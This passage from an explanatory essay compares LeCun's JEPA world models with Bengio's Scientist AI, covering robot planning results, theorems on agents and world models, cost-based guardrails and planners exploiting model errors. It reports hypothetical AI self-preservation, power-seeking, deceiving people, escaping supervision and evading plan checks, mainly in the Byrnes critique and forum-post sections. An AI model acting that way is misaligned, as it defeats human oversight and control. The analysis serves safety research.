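
However, a model that can predict that a cook is about to rinse a sponge still can't predict how a robot's gripper will respond to a command. To add that ability, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), on under 62 hours of video from a robot dataset called Droid. People had operated a robot arm by remote control, and the data included the state of its gripper in every frame. The researchers treated each change in the gripper's position, angle or opening as an action. They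 used about 23,000 recordings, including failed attempts, without using labels for the task or its outcome. The encoder had been trained on more than 16,000 times as much ordinary video.

V-JEPA 2-AC planned in much the same way as LeWM, the small JEPA from 2026. Assran and colleagues gave it a picture of the desired result, and it replanned after every action. They tested it in two labs that do not appear in Droid, with ten attempts per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a system that imitates robot demonstrations and was trained on over a million of them, then trained further on Droid.

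| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so small differences may be due to chance, but most of the differences are large. In one of the labs, the researchers also tested Cosmos, an Nvidia world model that generates video. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and failed every attempt to pick up an object and place it. This supports LeCun's view that a planner doesn't need to predict every pixel.

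The robots had considerable help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the robot grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model had to infer from the image which way the robot would move. When they mapped the energy for one simple movement, the lowest-energy action went in the right direction but only about half as far as the correct one.

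*World Models* (2026), a survey published a year later, calls the small amount of robot data a critical feature of the result. LeWM, which also came after that result, skips the action-free stage and learns only from recordings that include actions.

V-JEPA 2 suggests that observation can supply most of the data, but that a planner still needs some record of the effects of commands. The comparison with Octo doesn't show how much the video contributed, because the two systems differ in method as well as data. The result also helps Bengio's case, because people chose all the actions that V-JEPA 2-AC learned from, and the model learned from a fixed set of recordings without any reward.

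### What capable agents must know

Richens, Everitt and their colleagues at Google DeepMind have proved theorems that seem to tie world models more closely to agency. Richens and Everitt consider a decision-maker that sees part of its environment, makes a choice and receives a payoff. Somebody then changes the environment, for example by fixing one variable, and the decision-maker learns what has changed. If it always makes the best choice after any such change, or any random mixture of changes, the causal model behind the payoff can be reconstructed from its choices. The proof covers almost all problems of this kind, with only finely tuned exceptions.

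In the two-light example, suppose a ticket costs 65 cents and pays a dollar if Y is on. The decision-maker knows that somebody will either force X on, with probability *q*, or leave X alone and force Y off, in which case the ticket loses. If X causes Y, the ticket wins 80% of the time when X is forced on, so its overall chance of winning is 0.8*q* and the decision-maker should buy once *q* is above about 81%. If Y causes X, the overall chance is 0.5*q*, which is never above 50%, so the decision-maker should never buy. An observer can work out which light is the cause and how strong the effect is by raising *q* and noting when, if ever, the decision-maker starts to buy.

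If the choices are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. When the choices fall only slightly short of optimal, its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a different treatment. To judge their risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

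The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as diagnoses, although *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work on decisions that do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act. Their agent lives in an environment with a finite number of states, all of them visible, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. It accepts many goals, each a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. They prove that its responses to these goals reveal the probability *P* of any transition, with an error of at most:

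√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for *n* = 10 and at most about 0.07 for *n* = 100. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model.

The proof works by offering the agent two incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. Suppose a lever opens a door 80% of the time. An agent will pull it ten times, but must first commit to making the door open either more than *k* times or at most *k* times. A good agent chooses the higher target when *k* is 7 and the lower one when *k* is 8, which reveals roughly how often the lever works. Richens and colleagues also prove that this method fails for agents that care only about the next step, because such an agent can choose perfectly without a world model.

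The 2025 theorem holds however the agent was trained, so it could apply to a language model acting as an agent. If such an agent reliably achieves long-term goals in some environment, its behavior must encode an accurate model of that environment, even if nobody designed one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a policy for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. A follow-up paper to the theorem, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses an objection LeCun could raise, that real environments are never fully visible.

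### Why a world model doesn't need an agent

These theorems show that a capable agent has a world model, but not that every world model belongs to an agent. By the definition Richens and colleagues use, a printed table of how often each lever opens each door would be a world model, though it has no goals. They also describe passive oracles, the category in which they place Bengio's proposal, as "essentially world models".

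The word "agent" also has a broader meaning in the 2024 theorem than in LawZero's work, because the theorem covers classification as a type of decision. A program that correctly estimated patients' risks in every ward would satisfy the theorem without preferring one outcome for the patients to another.

The theorems also don't require an agent to collect its own data. Richens and Everitt point out that training for success gives a system an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the system still can't learn one that its data don't identify. To test the 2025 theorem, Richens and colleagues trained agents on recordings of random actions in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the world models recovered from them still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This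 result fits Klindt and colleagues' advice to collect data through nearly random exploration.

Acting successfully doesn't guarantee causal knowledge either. Richens and colleagues show that when two variables change at the same moment, an agent can be optimal for every goal in its environment without knowing which variable causes the other. The agent needs that knowledge only if the environment itself changes.

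However, the theorems imply that an accurate world model is enough to find good actions for any well-defined goal, without further data. This is a risk for Bengio's approach, because anyone who added a goal and a search procedure to a very good Predictor would have much of what they needed to build a capable agent.

### Experiments in a fixed dataset

Bengio answers the problem of the two lights by saying that somebody else can do the experiment. A dataset that stays fixed during training can still contain results from clinical trials, laboratory measurements and robot recordings like those in Droid. The Predictor can learn from "An engineer forced X on 20 times, and Y came on 16 times" as it would from any other statement.

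Bengio and colleagues also require the Predictor to distinguish between seeing something happen and making it happen, at least when the event is the release of its own answers. For example, a published price forecast may move the market. They suggest training the Predictor partly on statements about interventions, written in a notation where do(X = 1) means that somebody sets X to 1.

Existing records will have gaps, because nobody has tried most of the interventions that a user might ask about. The accuracy argument depends on the data eventually revealing everything about causes that the observable facts can reveal. But a fact counts as directly observable only if it has some chance of entering the dataset. If nobody ever forces X to occur, the data can meet this condition without revealing whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

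To fill such gaps, a system built around the Predictor could propose experiments for people to approve and carry out. Bengio and colleagues list hypothesis generation and scientific work among the Predictor's uses. The experimental results could not feed back into the current training run, but they could be added to the dataset for a later one.

### Whether choosing experiments brings goals back

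To propose useful experiments, the system needs a way to rank them. One standard measure is expected information gain, the average amount by which an experiment would reduce uncertainty. In the lights example, watching them once more has an expected gain of zero. Forcing X on once has an expected gain of about 0.07 bits, out of the one bit needed to settle which light is the cause. Ordinary code could calculate this from the Predictor's probabilities and rank a list of experiments, so the Predictor would not need to prefer any of them.

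But by LawZero's definition, the Predictor and the ranking code together would be goal-directed, because the ranking favors experiments that produce knowledge. Bengio's design would put this preference in the scaffold, where every choice must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. LeCun's curiosity drive would also be explicit, but his robot could act on it directly. In Bengio's system, people could reject a proposal before it was carried out.

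An explicit rule for choosing experiments can still be dangerous. The most informative way to test whether a chemical is poisonous may be to give it to people, so a guardrail would have to check every proposal for harm. If an experiment is safe under some plausible explanations and harmful under others, a cautious guardrail should block it. Blocking it protects people but also keeps the system from learning about some of the hazards it understands least.

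The risk also depends on how far ahead the rule plans. A rule that picks the next experiment from a short list has little room for strategy, but one that plans years of research would favor anything that makes later experiments easier, including more computing power and the system's own continued operation. These are instrumental goals, and a system that seeks knowledge has the same reasons to pursue them as a system that seeks profit. Planning only one experiment ahead would reduce the danger, but it would miss experiments that are useful only in combination with later ones.

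### What passivity costs in speed

Suppose a dial has 1,000 positions, and a lamp is on at every position from some unknown point upward. A system that can turn the dial needs at most ten tries to find that point, because each try halves the range. A system that watches somebody turn the dial at random must see both the last unlit position and the first lit one, which takes about 1,500 observations on average.

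A system that proposes experiments could also find the position in ten tries, but each try would have to wait for approval. If approval takes a day, the search takes ten days. Proposing experiments in batches would shorten the search to two days but increase the number of tries to 62. On the first day, people could test 31 evenly spaced positions, which would leave at most 32 possible answers. On the second day, 31 more tests would identify the right one.

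The Predictor would not need retraining after each batch, because the scaffold could include the latest results in the query. Results too large to fit in a query would have to be added in the next training run.

How much the delay matters depends on the experiment. A clinical trial can take years, so a week of review hardly slows it down. A robot that finds the floor unexpectedly slippery can't wait that long. LeCun's robot could adjust its world model after every action by comparing its prediction with what happened. Richens and colleagues note that even an agent that learns by acting is limited by how fast the world responds.

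AI research is a harder case for Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes using Scientist AI to help build smarter AI systems more safely, and describes this work as particularly dangerous to give to agents. Many AI experiments are computer programs that finish within hours, so human approval could easily become the slowest step. A competing agent that approved its own experiments would then learn faster.

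## LeCun's hard-wired objectives and the problem of writing them

LeCun's robot would choose all its actions, including experiments, by searching for those with a low predicted cost. Its safety would therefore depend heavily on what its designers wrote into that cost.

### The cost module

In his 2022 paper, LeCun splits the cost of a state *s*, which can be the present state or a predicted one, into two parts:

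*C*(*s*) = *IC*(*s*) + *TC*(*s*)

*IC* is the intrinsic cost and *TC* is the trainable cost, or critic. Each is a weighted sum of separate terms:

*IC*(*s*) = *u*₁*IC*₁(*s*) + … + *u*ₖ*IC*ₖ(*s*)

*TC*(*s*) = *v*₁*TC*₁(*s*) + … + *v*ₗ*TC*ₗ(*s*)

Each term gives the robot one drive. LeCun suggests hard-wired terms that penalize excessive force on the robot's body, dangerous heat or chemicals, and low energy reserves. These terms would serve as its pain, fear and hunger. Other terms would encourage it to stand up or explore. Social terms would lower the cost when people nearby are joyful or praise the robot, and raise it when those people are in pain.

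LeCun wants these terms to be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". If a robot could retrain its own pain term, for instance, it could meet its objective by setting the term to zero, and would then have no reason to avoid damage.

The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The robot stores past states and their intrinsic costs, and training adjusts the critic so that its output for a past state is close to the intrinsic cost some time later, usually by minimizing the squared difference. Suppose that standing next to a hot oven has an intrinsic cost of 0, but one time in four it leads to a burn with an intrinsic cost of 8. The critic's best prediction is the average, 2, so the robot can learn to keep its distance without simulating every possible accident. The critic can also represent subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen door.

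The configurator, which prepares the robot for each task, sets all the weights. Suppose the robot is carrying a hot pan and a person is in the way. Squeezing past has a task cost of 2 and a hard-wired cost of 5 for coming too close to someone. Waiting has a task cost of 6 and no other cost. If both weights are 1, squeezing past has a total cost of 7, so the robot waits. If the configurator halves the weight on closeness, the total falls to 4.5 and the robot squeezes past the person, even though the hard-wired term has not changed.

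Designers could prevent the configurator from changing the weights of safety terms. Even then, a large enough gain on the task would outweigh any finite penalty, because the objective is a weighted sum. LeCun often says that his systems would act "subject to" guardrails, which suggests a limit that no gain can outweigh, but his equations contain only costs.

### Guardrails and the case for objectives

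In his 2024 slides, LeCun described guardrail objectives as immutable terms that ensure safety. The diagrams in *World Models*, his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, show these guardrails separately from the task objective. The task cost applies to the final state of a plan, while guardrail costs apply to the states along the way, so a robot can't make up for a dangerous route simply by reaching its goal.

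LeCun gave some examples of hard-wired objectives in a 2025 LinkedIn post, which The Decoder summarized in *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*. The main guardrails would be empathy and submission to humans. The AI would also have many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

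The knife rule is fairly easy to turn into a cost. Engineers can measure the arm's speed and its distance from the nearest person, and make the cost rise when the arm is both fast and close. Nobody has a comparable measurement for empathy. Submission is also hard to turn into a cost, because designers would have to decide whom the robot should obey when two people give conflicting orders, and whether an order counts if the robot talked someone into giving it.

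LeCun prefers objectives to the older method of programming each behavior along with the conditions that trigger it. He argues that an objective is much simpler to engineer because designers only have to describe what they want. It is also more robust, because unexpected conditions can make a fixed behavior useless. For example, a robot programmed to carry a cup along a set path will walk into a chair that somebody has moved into the way, but one whose objective penalizes spills and collisions can find another route.

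This is a good argument against lists of behaviors, but it relies on the robot finding solutions that its designers did not think of, including some they might have forbidden. LeCun also mentions a way to avoid writing the objective: the robot could watch experts and infer what they seem to be optimizing. But the inferred objective would become part of the trainable critic, so it would lack the protection that LeCun gives the intrinsic cost.

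### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes works full time on how to write such costs. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he objects that LeCun's paper offers a few phrases about empathy and social behavior, but no code and no detailed argument that a machine with these drives would be kind or controllable.

Byrnes starts with the drives unrelated to kindness. A robot hard-wired to avoid running low on energy has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging, even if that means deceiving people or taking control of the power supply. A curious robot has a similar reason to escape supervision if people might not give it enough new things to explore. Designers could leave these drives out, but Byrnes thinks the system may need curiosity to work at all. He also argues that a useful goal, such as designing a better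 solar cell, would create much the same incentives.

Byrnes also doesn't think that treating the machine well would be enough. A person without a conscience may cooperate only as long as it benefits them, and a machine with only selfish drives could do the same. He wants a machine that treats kindness as an end in itself, which requires someone to deliberately build in a drive for it.

He then tries to build one from LeCun's description. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: is the robot interacting with people, are people nearby feeling joy, is the robot in human company, is someone praising it, and is someone in pain? Engineers would combine the scores, counting pain negatively, and train a network to predict the result. They would then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

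Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin until they thank it for continuing. It could get top marks on the first four questions and the lowest possible mark for pain. He means this as an illustration, not a prediction, because the frozen network could go wrong in a huge number of other ways.

The same weakness appears in ordinary situations. If the cost rises when the robot perceives someone in pain, the robot can lower it by helping the person or by leaving the room. One commenter on the essay makes a similar point about people who avoid hearing about harm they have caused.

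Training the network on more examples would remove some of these mistakes, but a machine that invents new technology will create situations unlike any in the training data. The frozen network and the critic would both have to score those situations, while the planner searched for whatever they scored most favorably.

Byrnes concludes that a capable machine built from LeCun's sketch would almost certainly turn against people. His evidence does not fully support this, because the conclusion depends on his guess about how LeCun would implement the social drives, as he partly acknowledges. He also concludes that nobody has proposed an objective that gives strong grounds for trusting a machine with human-level planning and scientific ability. This second conclusion does not depend on his guess, and a single good proposal would refute it. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he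 complains that the people building such agents still give the question little thought.

Byrnes does not consider the problem hopeless. In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, he suggests that human social instincts show that suitable drives can exist. He has also guessed that the human counterpart of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode. Engineers could easily hard-wire something of that length, but nobody knows what it should contain.

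### A fixed cost and a changing representation

The intrinsic cost takes its input from the perception module and the world model, which both keep learning while the cost itself stays fixed. Byrnes raised this in the comments on his essay and said he was confused about how it was supposed to work.

Suppose the robot represents a scene with two numbers, the distance to the nearest person and the charge in its battery. A hard-wired term adds a penalty whenever the first number is low. If the engineers retrain the encoder from scratch, the two numbers might swap places. The world model would predict just as well as before, but the term would now penalize a low battery instead of closeness to a person.

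This could happen even under the ideal conditions of Klindt and colleagues' proof. The proof allows for a rotation or reflection, and swapping two numbers is a reflection. If the robot instead kept updating its existing encoder, the numbers' meanings would probably drift slowly, which might be harder to notice.

Engineers could freeze the encoder, as Assran and colleagues did before training V-JEPA 2-AC, but then the robot could never learn to represent anything new. They could instead retrain the part of the cost that interprets the representation after every update to the encoder, but that part would no longer be immutable, and its safety would depend on the retraining.

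Another commenter replies to Byrnes that "immutable" can mean learning very slowly, at the pace at which engineers release new versions. The world model would also have to change slowly enough for the cost, the monitoring tools and people's understanding to keep up. The commenter suggests that its higher levels might change little over any five-year period. The machine would then lose much of the ability to adapt quickly to new situations that LeCun wants it to have.

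A simpler option is to connect some costs directly to sensors, which works for battery charge or the force on an arm. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, point out that many of the innate signals that guide learning in animals are also simple. Infants' preference for faces, for example, amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. The output of a detector for that shape would keep the same meaning while the rest of the system learned. But a drawing could also trigger the detector, so it is the kind of crude proxy that worries Byrnes. It would also be of little use for planning, because a JEPA predicts representations rather than the images the detector needs.

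Dupoux and colleagues also propose a hard-wired controller that, much like the configurator, decides when a system should explore, plan or act. Engineers would develop the controller by simulating millions of lifetimes and adjusting the system's starting design to improve a fitness score. They would make only the fitness score and the simulated environments by hand. They would therefore still have to write an objective, but it would shape the machine's drives indirectly.

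Evolution shaped animals in a similar way. They pursue proxies for reproductive success, such as play and exploration, and sometimes develop addictions or harm themselves. Dupoux and colleagues warn that artificial agents could be vulnerable in the same way. They also accept that giving a system more freedom to explore makes it harder to guarantee that it will keep to its intended objectives, and suggest that people may need to audit or constrain the controller. LeCun has therefore accepted a good part of Byrnes's concern, though for systems that he and his co-authors think are probably decades away.

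Even a representation that stays the same can lack information that a safety term needs. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A learned safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax went above 72°C. When the world model had learned from both color and infrared images, the filter succeeded in all 20 trials. When the model had learned from color images alone, the filter failed 85% of the time, because those images revealed little about temperature.

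A routine check could have missed the problem because a classifier using the color representation labeled 87% of the examples correctly. When safe and unsafe examples counted equally, its accuracy was only 63%, not much better than guessing. Training with infrared images helped even when the robot later had only a color camera, although it also made the robot more cautious. But the designers had to know in advance that temperature mattered. JEPA adds to this difficulty because its encoder is designed to leave out details.

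### Laws, testing and inspection

LeCun tells critics who say that nobody can write down human values that nobody has to do it all at once. In a 2019 Facebook debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, he compared a machine's objectives to innate human drives, which education and laws supplement. Legislators ban particular harms without a complete theory of good conduct, and they pass new laws when new harms appear. LeCun expects engineers to add terms to an objective in the same way. Hard-wired terms would have an advantage over laws, which people can choose to break.

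But laws work partly because of the people who follow and interpret them. Most people would not injure a neighbor even if it were legal, and a judge can interpret a badly worded law in light of its purpose. A machine that had only the written terms would lack that decency and judgment.

The comparison also conflicts with the 2022 paper, which rules out changes to the intrinsic cost, whether learned or external. Engineers who added terms after an accident would be making an external change. LeCun presumably means that neither the robot nor its users could change the cost, but its makers could still correct the next version.

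He expects such corrections to keep pace with the technology. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he argued that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a system able to dominate humanity could not appear suddenly (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

Gradual refinement works well when failures are visible and limited. If a robot swings a knife too close to a mannequin, engineers can raise the penalty and try again. They would learn much less from a machine that cooperated only out of self-interest, since it would pass the same tests as a kind one. Byrnes also worries that if the rest of the architecture works first, researchers could publish instructions for building capable, indifferent machines long before anyone knows how to write a better cost function.

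LeCun's design makes some problems easier to find. Engineers could list the terms in the cost, check how each is weighted and record how much each contributed to a decision. They can't do this with approval training, which spreads its effects across a language model's weights. Byrnes agrees that it helps to know which part of a system is the world model and which is the critic. But a term for empathy would probably contain a trained network, as in his example, and freezing a network doesn't make it easier to understand.

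*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post from soon after LeCun's paper, makes a similar argument about plans. Because the world model only predicts, people could examine the future it predicts for a plan and stop the plan if that future contained a catastrophe. A system that goes straight from what it sees to an action would give them no predicted future to examine.

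This depends on people being able to interpret the predicted states. One commenter objects that the states would still be "a big old pile of vectors". Byrnes expects interpretation to be extraordinarily hard, but even harder in other designs. The post also warns that if engineers train all the modules together, the world model or configurator could start making its own decisions, and that a powerful agent could learn to avoid the checks. According to the post, safety would depend largely on how thoroughly the people deploying a system check its plans. The post cites a rule of thumb from computer engineering that each extra nine of reliability multiplies the cost by ten, so going from 99% to 99.99% would make the checks a hundred times more expensive.

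### Guardrails in published work

Neither LeCun nor AMI Labs appears to have published a specific guardrail objective, or a test of one, in 2025 or 2026. AMI Labs promises guardrails on its website but doesn't describe them there, and LeCun's Brown lecture includes guardrails in its diagrams without giving a formula for them. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) explains that the standard planning cost for a JEPA is the distance to a goal. This cost includes no safety term.

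Researchers at the University of Michigan, the University of Illinois and Toyota have come closer. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) used LeWM, the small JEPA that LeCun helped develop, to park simulated vehicles from overhead images. The vehicles had to avoid collisions and stay inside the permitted area, and the tractor-trailer also had to avoid jackknifing. They ran 96 scenarios with a car, 96 with a tractor-trailer, and 96 with a car in a realistic reconstruction of a real parking lot.

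One version of the planner used a safety cost much like LeCun's. A network used LeWM's predictions to estimate how close the vehicle would come to an obstacle, and the planner added a large penalty to any plan that seemed likely to hit one. Still, 36.5% of the car episodes, 41.7% of the tractor-trailer episodes and 12.5% of the episodes in the realistic lot were unsafe. The researchers attribute this to errors in the predictions and in the safety estimate, and point out that a finite penalty can't guarantee that a limit holds.

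The full system instead rejected unsafe plans. It translated LeWM's predictions into physical positions, added a margin for error and accepted a plan only if the vehicle could also stop safely. It had no unsafe episodes in 288 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. It parked successfully in 82% to 99% of trials, depending on the setting, compared with 29% to 57% for the version with the penalty. When the researchers switched off the safety check but kept the same method of predicting positions, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer episodes were unsafe.

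These results support the argument that a separate world model makes plans easier to check, since LeWM's own training included no information about safety. They give less support to LeCun's idea of guardrails as costs, because the check that worked was a threshold for rejecting plans, which is closer to the guardrail Bengio proposes. The check's mathematical guarantee covers errors in the vehicle's predicted motion but not mistakes in recognizing unsafe areas. It also assumes that obstacles stay still, so it would not cover a child running across the parking lot.

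The simulator also made the task easier, because it could label every unsafe area and calculate every collision exactly. LeCun's rules about knives and running people over could be tested in a similar way. To test submission or empathy, researchers would first need a reliable way to label instances of them, and Byrnes's five-question example shows how easily such labels can be wrong.

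## Choosing actions by optimization at run time

In LeCun's design, a robot searches for actions with low predicted costs each time it plans. This makes the robot's aims easy to read and change, but the search also tends to pick plans whose costs the world model has underestimated.

### The planning loop

LeCun calls deliberate planning "Mode-2". One round goes as follows:

1. The perception module turns the sensor readings into a representation of the current state.
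2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as the next ten movements of an arm.
3. The world model predicts the state after each action, using each prediction as the starting point for the next.
4. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until it finds a sequence with a low cost.
6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts again from what it then observes.

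Engineers call this model-predictive control and have used it since the 1950s. They traditionally wrote the equations describing the machine by hand, whereas LeCun's system would learn its world model and part of its cost function.

There are two common ways to improve a plan in step 5. A gradient planner calculates how the total cost would change if each action changed slightly, then shifts every action in the direction that lowers the cost. This is how engineers train a network, except that the actions change and the weights stay fixed. The cross-entropy method uses sampling instead. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tests the standard version, in which the planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After 30 rounds it has examined 9,000 candidates.

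*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, compared four planners and found that the cross-entropy method worked best overall. Gradient planners did well when the robot could move steadily closer to its goal, but they often got stuck when it first had to move away, for instance to get around a wall.

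### The case for controllability

A person can give such a robot a new task by changing the goal, without changing the world model. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) counts this as a main advantage of LeCun's architecture over imitation and reinforcement learning. In slides from July 2023, LeCun applied the same idea to conversation. He proposed a system that plans an abstract representation of its answer, subject to costs for factuality and toxicity, and then uses a language model to put the answer into words. He wrote that minimizing costs "gives guarantees" and removes the need for fine-tuning on human feedback.

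People could also check a plan before the robot carries it out, as *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* proposes. A commenter on the post adds that each action would have a clear explanation, because the planner chooses it for the low-cost state that the world model predicts will follow.

Suppose a robot can carry a tray straight through a group of people (plan A) or around them (plan B). Each plan's total cost is its task cost plus a weight times its safety cost.

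| | Task cost | Safety cost | Total with safety weight 1 | Total with safety weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, true costs | 1 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Plan B, true costs | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Plan A, misjudged by the world model | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The designers can change the robot's behavior by editing one number, the weight. At a weight of 1 the plans tie, and at a weight of 5 plan B wins with the lower score, 4 to 16.

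But if the world model predicts a safety cost of 0.5 for plan A, that plan has the lower total cost, 3.5 against 4, and the search selects it. The robot then walks into the group, even though the designers wrote a sensible objective and the search minimized it correctly. A safety weight above 6 would have prevented this, but the designers would have to know about the error to choose that weight, and no weight would help if the predicted safety cost were zero. Inspecting the plan in advance might not help either, because the inspector would see the same mistaken prediction.

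### How search selects errors

A world model can cause this problem even if it overestimates costs as often as it underestimates them, because the planner is more likely to choose a plan whose cost is underestimated. The planner usually discards a plan whose cost is overestimated, and that error does no harm beyond a missed opportunity.

Suppose many plans are equally good, and the estimate of each has an independent random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will be overestimated by about 1.5*s* if the search considers 10 plans, 2.5*s* if it considers 100, and 3.2*s* if it considers 1,000. The world model is equally accurate in all three cases, but a search over more plans is more likely to include one with a large overestimate.

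Plans differ in quality, so part of a plan's apparent advantage is usually real. If true costs vary as much as the prediction errors do, and both follow bell curves, about half of the advantage is real. This share falls as the search closes in on good plans, because the remaining candidates have similar true costs and the differences in their predicted costs come increasingly from error. Tian and colleagues measured this in a simple navigation task. After 10 rounds of search, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. After 20 rounds, 44% did.

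Rare but serious errors are a bigger worry for safety. If one random plan in 1,000 exploits a serious flaw in the world model, a planner that tries 10 plans has a 1% chance of finding such a plan. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 9,000 it is over 99.9%. A gradient planner can follow the slope of the predicted cost toward the flaw instead of finding it by chance. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that each gradient step combines a change that lowers the true cost with one that makes the prediction more optimistic.

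### Experiments with learned world models

LeCun and his co-authors have seen this happen in their own models. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) ran a gradient planner on DINO-WM in a simulated maze. The planner steadily reduced the predicted distance to the goal, but its plans did not reduce the distance in the simulator. The cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between predicted and simulated distance, which suggested that sampling was safer.

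Tian and colleagues found that sampling has the same problem if the search runs long enough. Their main test, Wall, requires an agent to pass through a door between two rooms. They gave DINO-WM 148 problems and carried out the current plan after every round. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. At round 30, the planner's current plans failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

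They ran the same test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven later failed between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six failed at most 8%.

The researchers traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it did in the images, so the model learned to underestimate how far an action moves the agent. The usual measure of prediction error looked normal, but the planner, optimizing against the flawed model, chose oversized movements. After the researchers trained the model further on corrected positions, it succeeded 82% of the time.

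Before the correction, the predicted cost was almost useless for telling which plans would fail. Given one plan that worked and one that did not, using the predicted cost to pick out the failure would have succeeded 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. This weakens the case for checking plans in advance, at least when the check relies on the same predictions.

Liu and colleagues found that how accurately a world model predicts the results of plans depends on where the plans come from. They used a hierarchical JEPA to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. At each of 300 points, they ran eight candidate plans from the same starting state and compared the results with the model's predictions. When the plans came from recorded movements, the predictions identified the best of the eight 27% of the time, about twice as often as chance. When the plans came from a long gradient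 search against the same model, the predictions identified the best one 12% of the time, no better than chance. The average gap between predicted and actual results was 1.9 for plans from recorded movements and 17.4 for plans from the search.

All these planners were designed to reach a goal, and none had a safety term in its cost function. But a safety term that relies on the same predictions would be open to the same errors. In the *JEPA-Shield* study, simulated vehicles with such a term still behaved unsafely in up to 42% of episodes.

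### Remedies and their limits

In his 2023 slides, LeCun listed planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem and said planners should avoid bad plans in "uncertain parts of the space". Researchers have since tried several ways to avoid such plans. Tian and colleagues compared some of them on Wall, using a single search without replanning.

| Remedy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
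| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Compare planned actions with predicted movement | 76% |
| Correct the training data | 82% |

The penalty for disagreement marks a plan as risky when several world models predict different outcomes for it. For example, it would flag plan A if one model assigned the plan a safety cost of 0.5 and another assigned it 3. But models trained on the same faulty data may all wrongly assign it 0.5, and the penalty would then miss the error.

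Tian and colleagues devised the comparison of actions with movement. A small additional network estimates the total movement needed to get from one predicted state to the next. If the planned actions give a different total, the planner adds a penalty. The penalty helped all seven combinations that had lost many solved problems, but did not significantly improve the other six.

Planning fewer steps ahead gives errors less time to build up. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives a limit on how far a plan can fall short of the best one, with the limit growing roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Terver and colleagues warn that prediction errors can grow exponentially. When Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms, they planned only one action at a time and limited each movement to about 13 centimeters because larger movements were rare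 in the training data.

However, a planner cannot avoid harm that occurs after its horizon. A robot that plans two seconds ahead won't foresee that a cloth left on a stove will catch fire. LeCun would rely on the critic to predict such later harm, but the critic is a trained network too, so a search can exploit its errors in the same way.

**Frequent replanning.** A robot that observes the result of each action and replans can correct many mistakes, but it can't undo an injury. On Wall, the first plan solved 54% of problems and a second attempt raised the total to 88%, though these searches also stopped after 10 rounds, before the plans began to get worse. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%. *Stuck in Place* (2026) notes that frequent replanning can hide a world model's errors in ranking actions. It also describes robots that stop moving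 because the same error recurs every time they plan.

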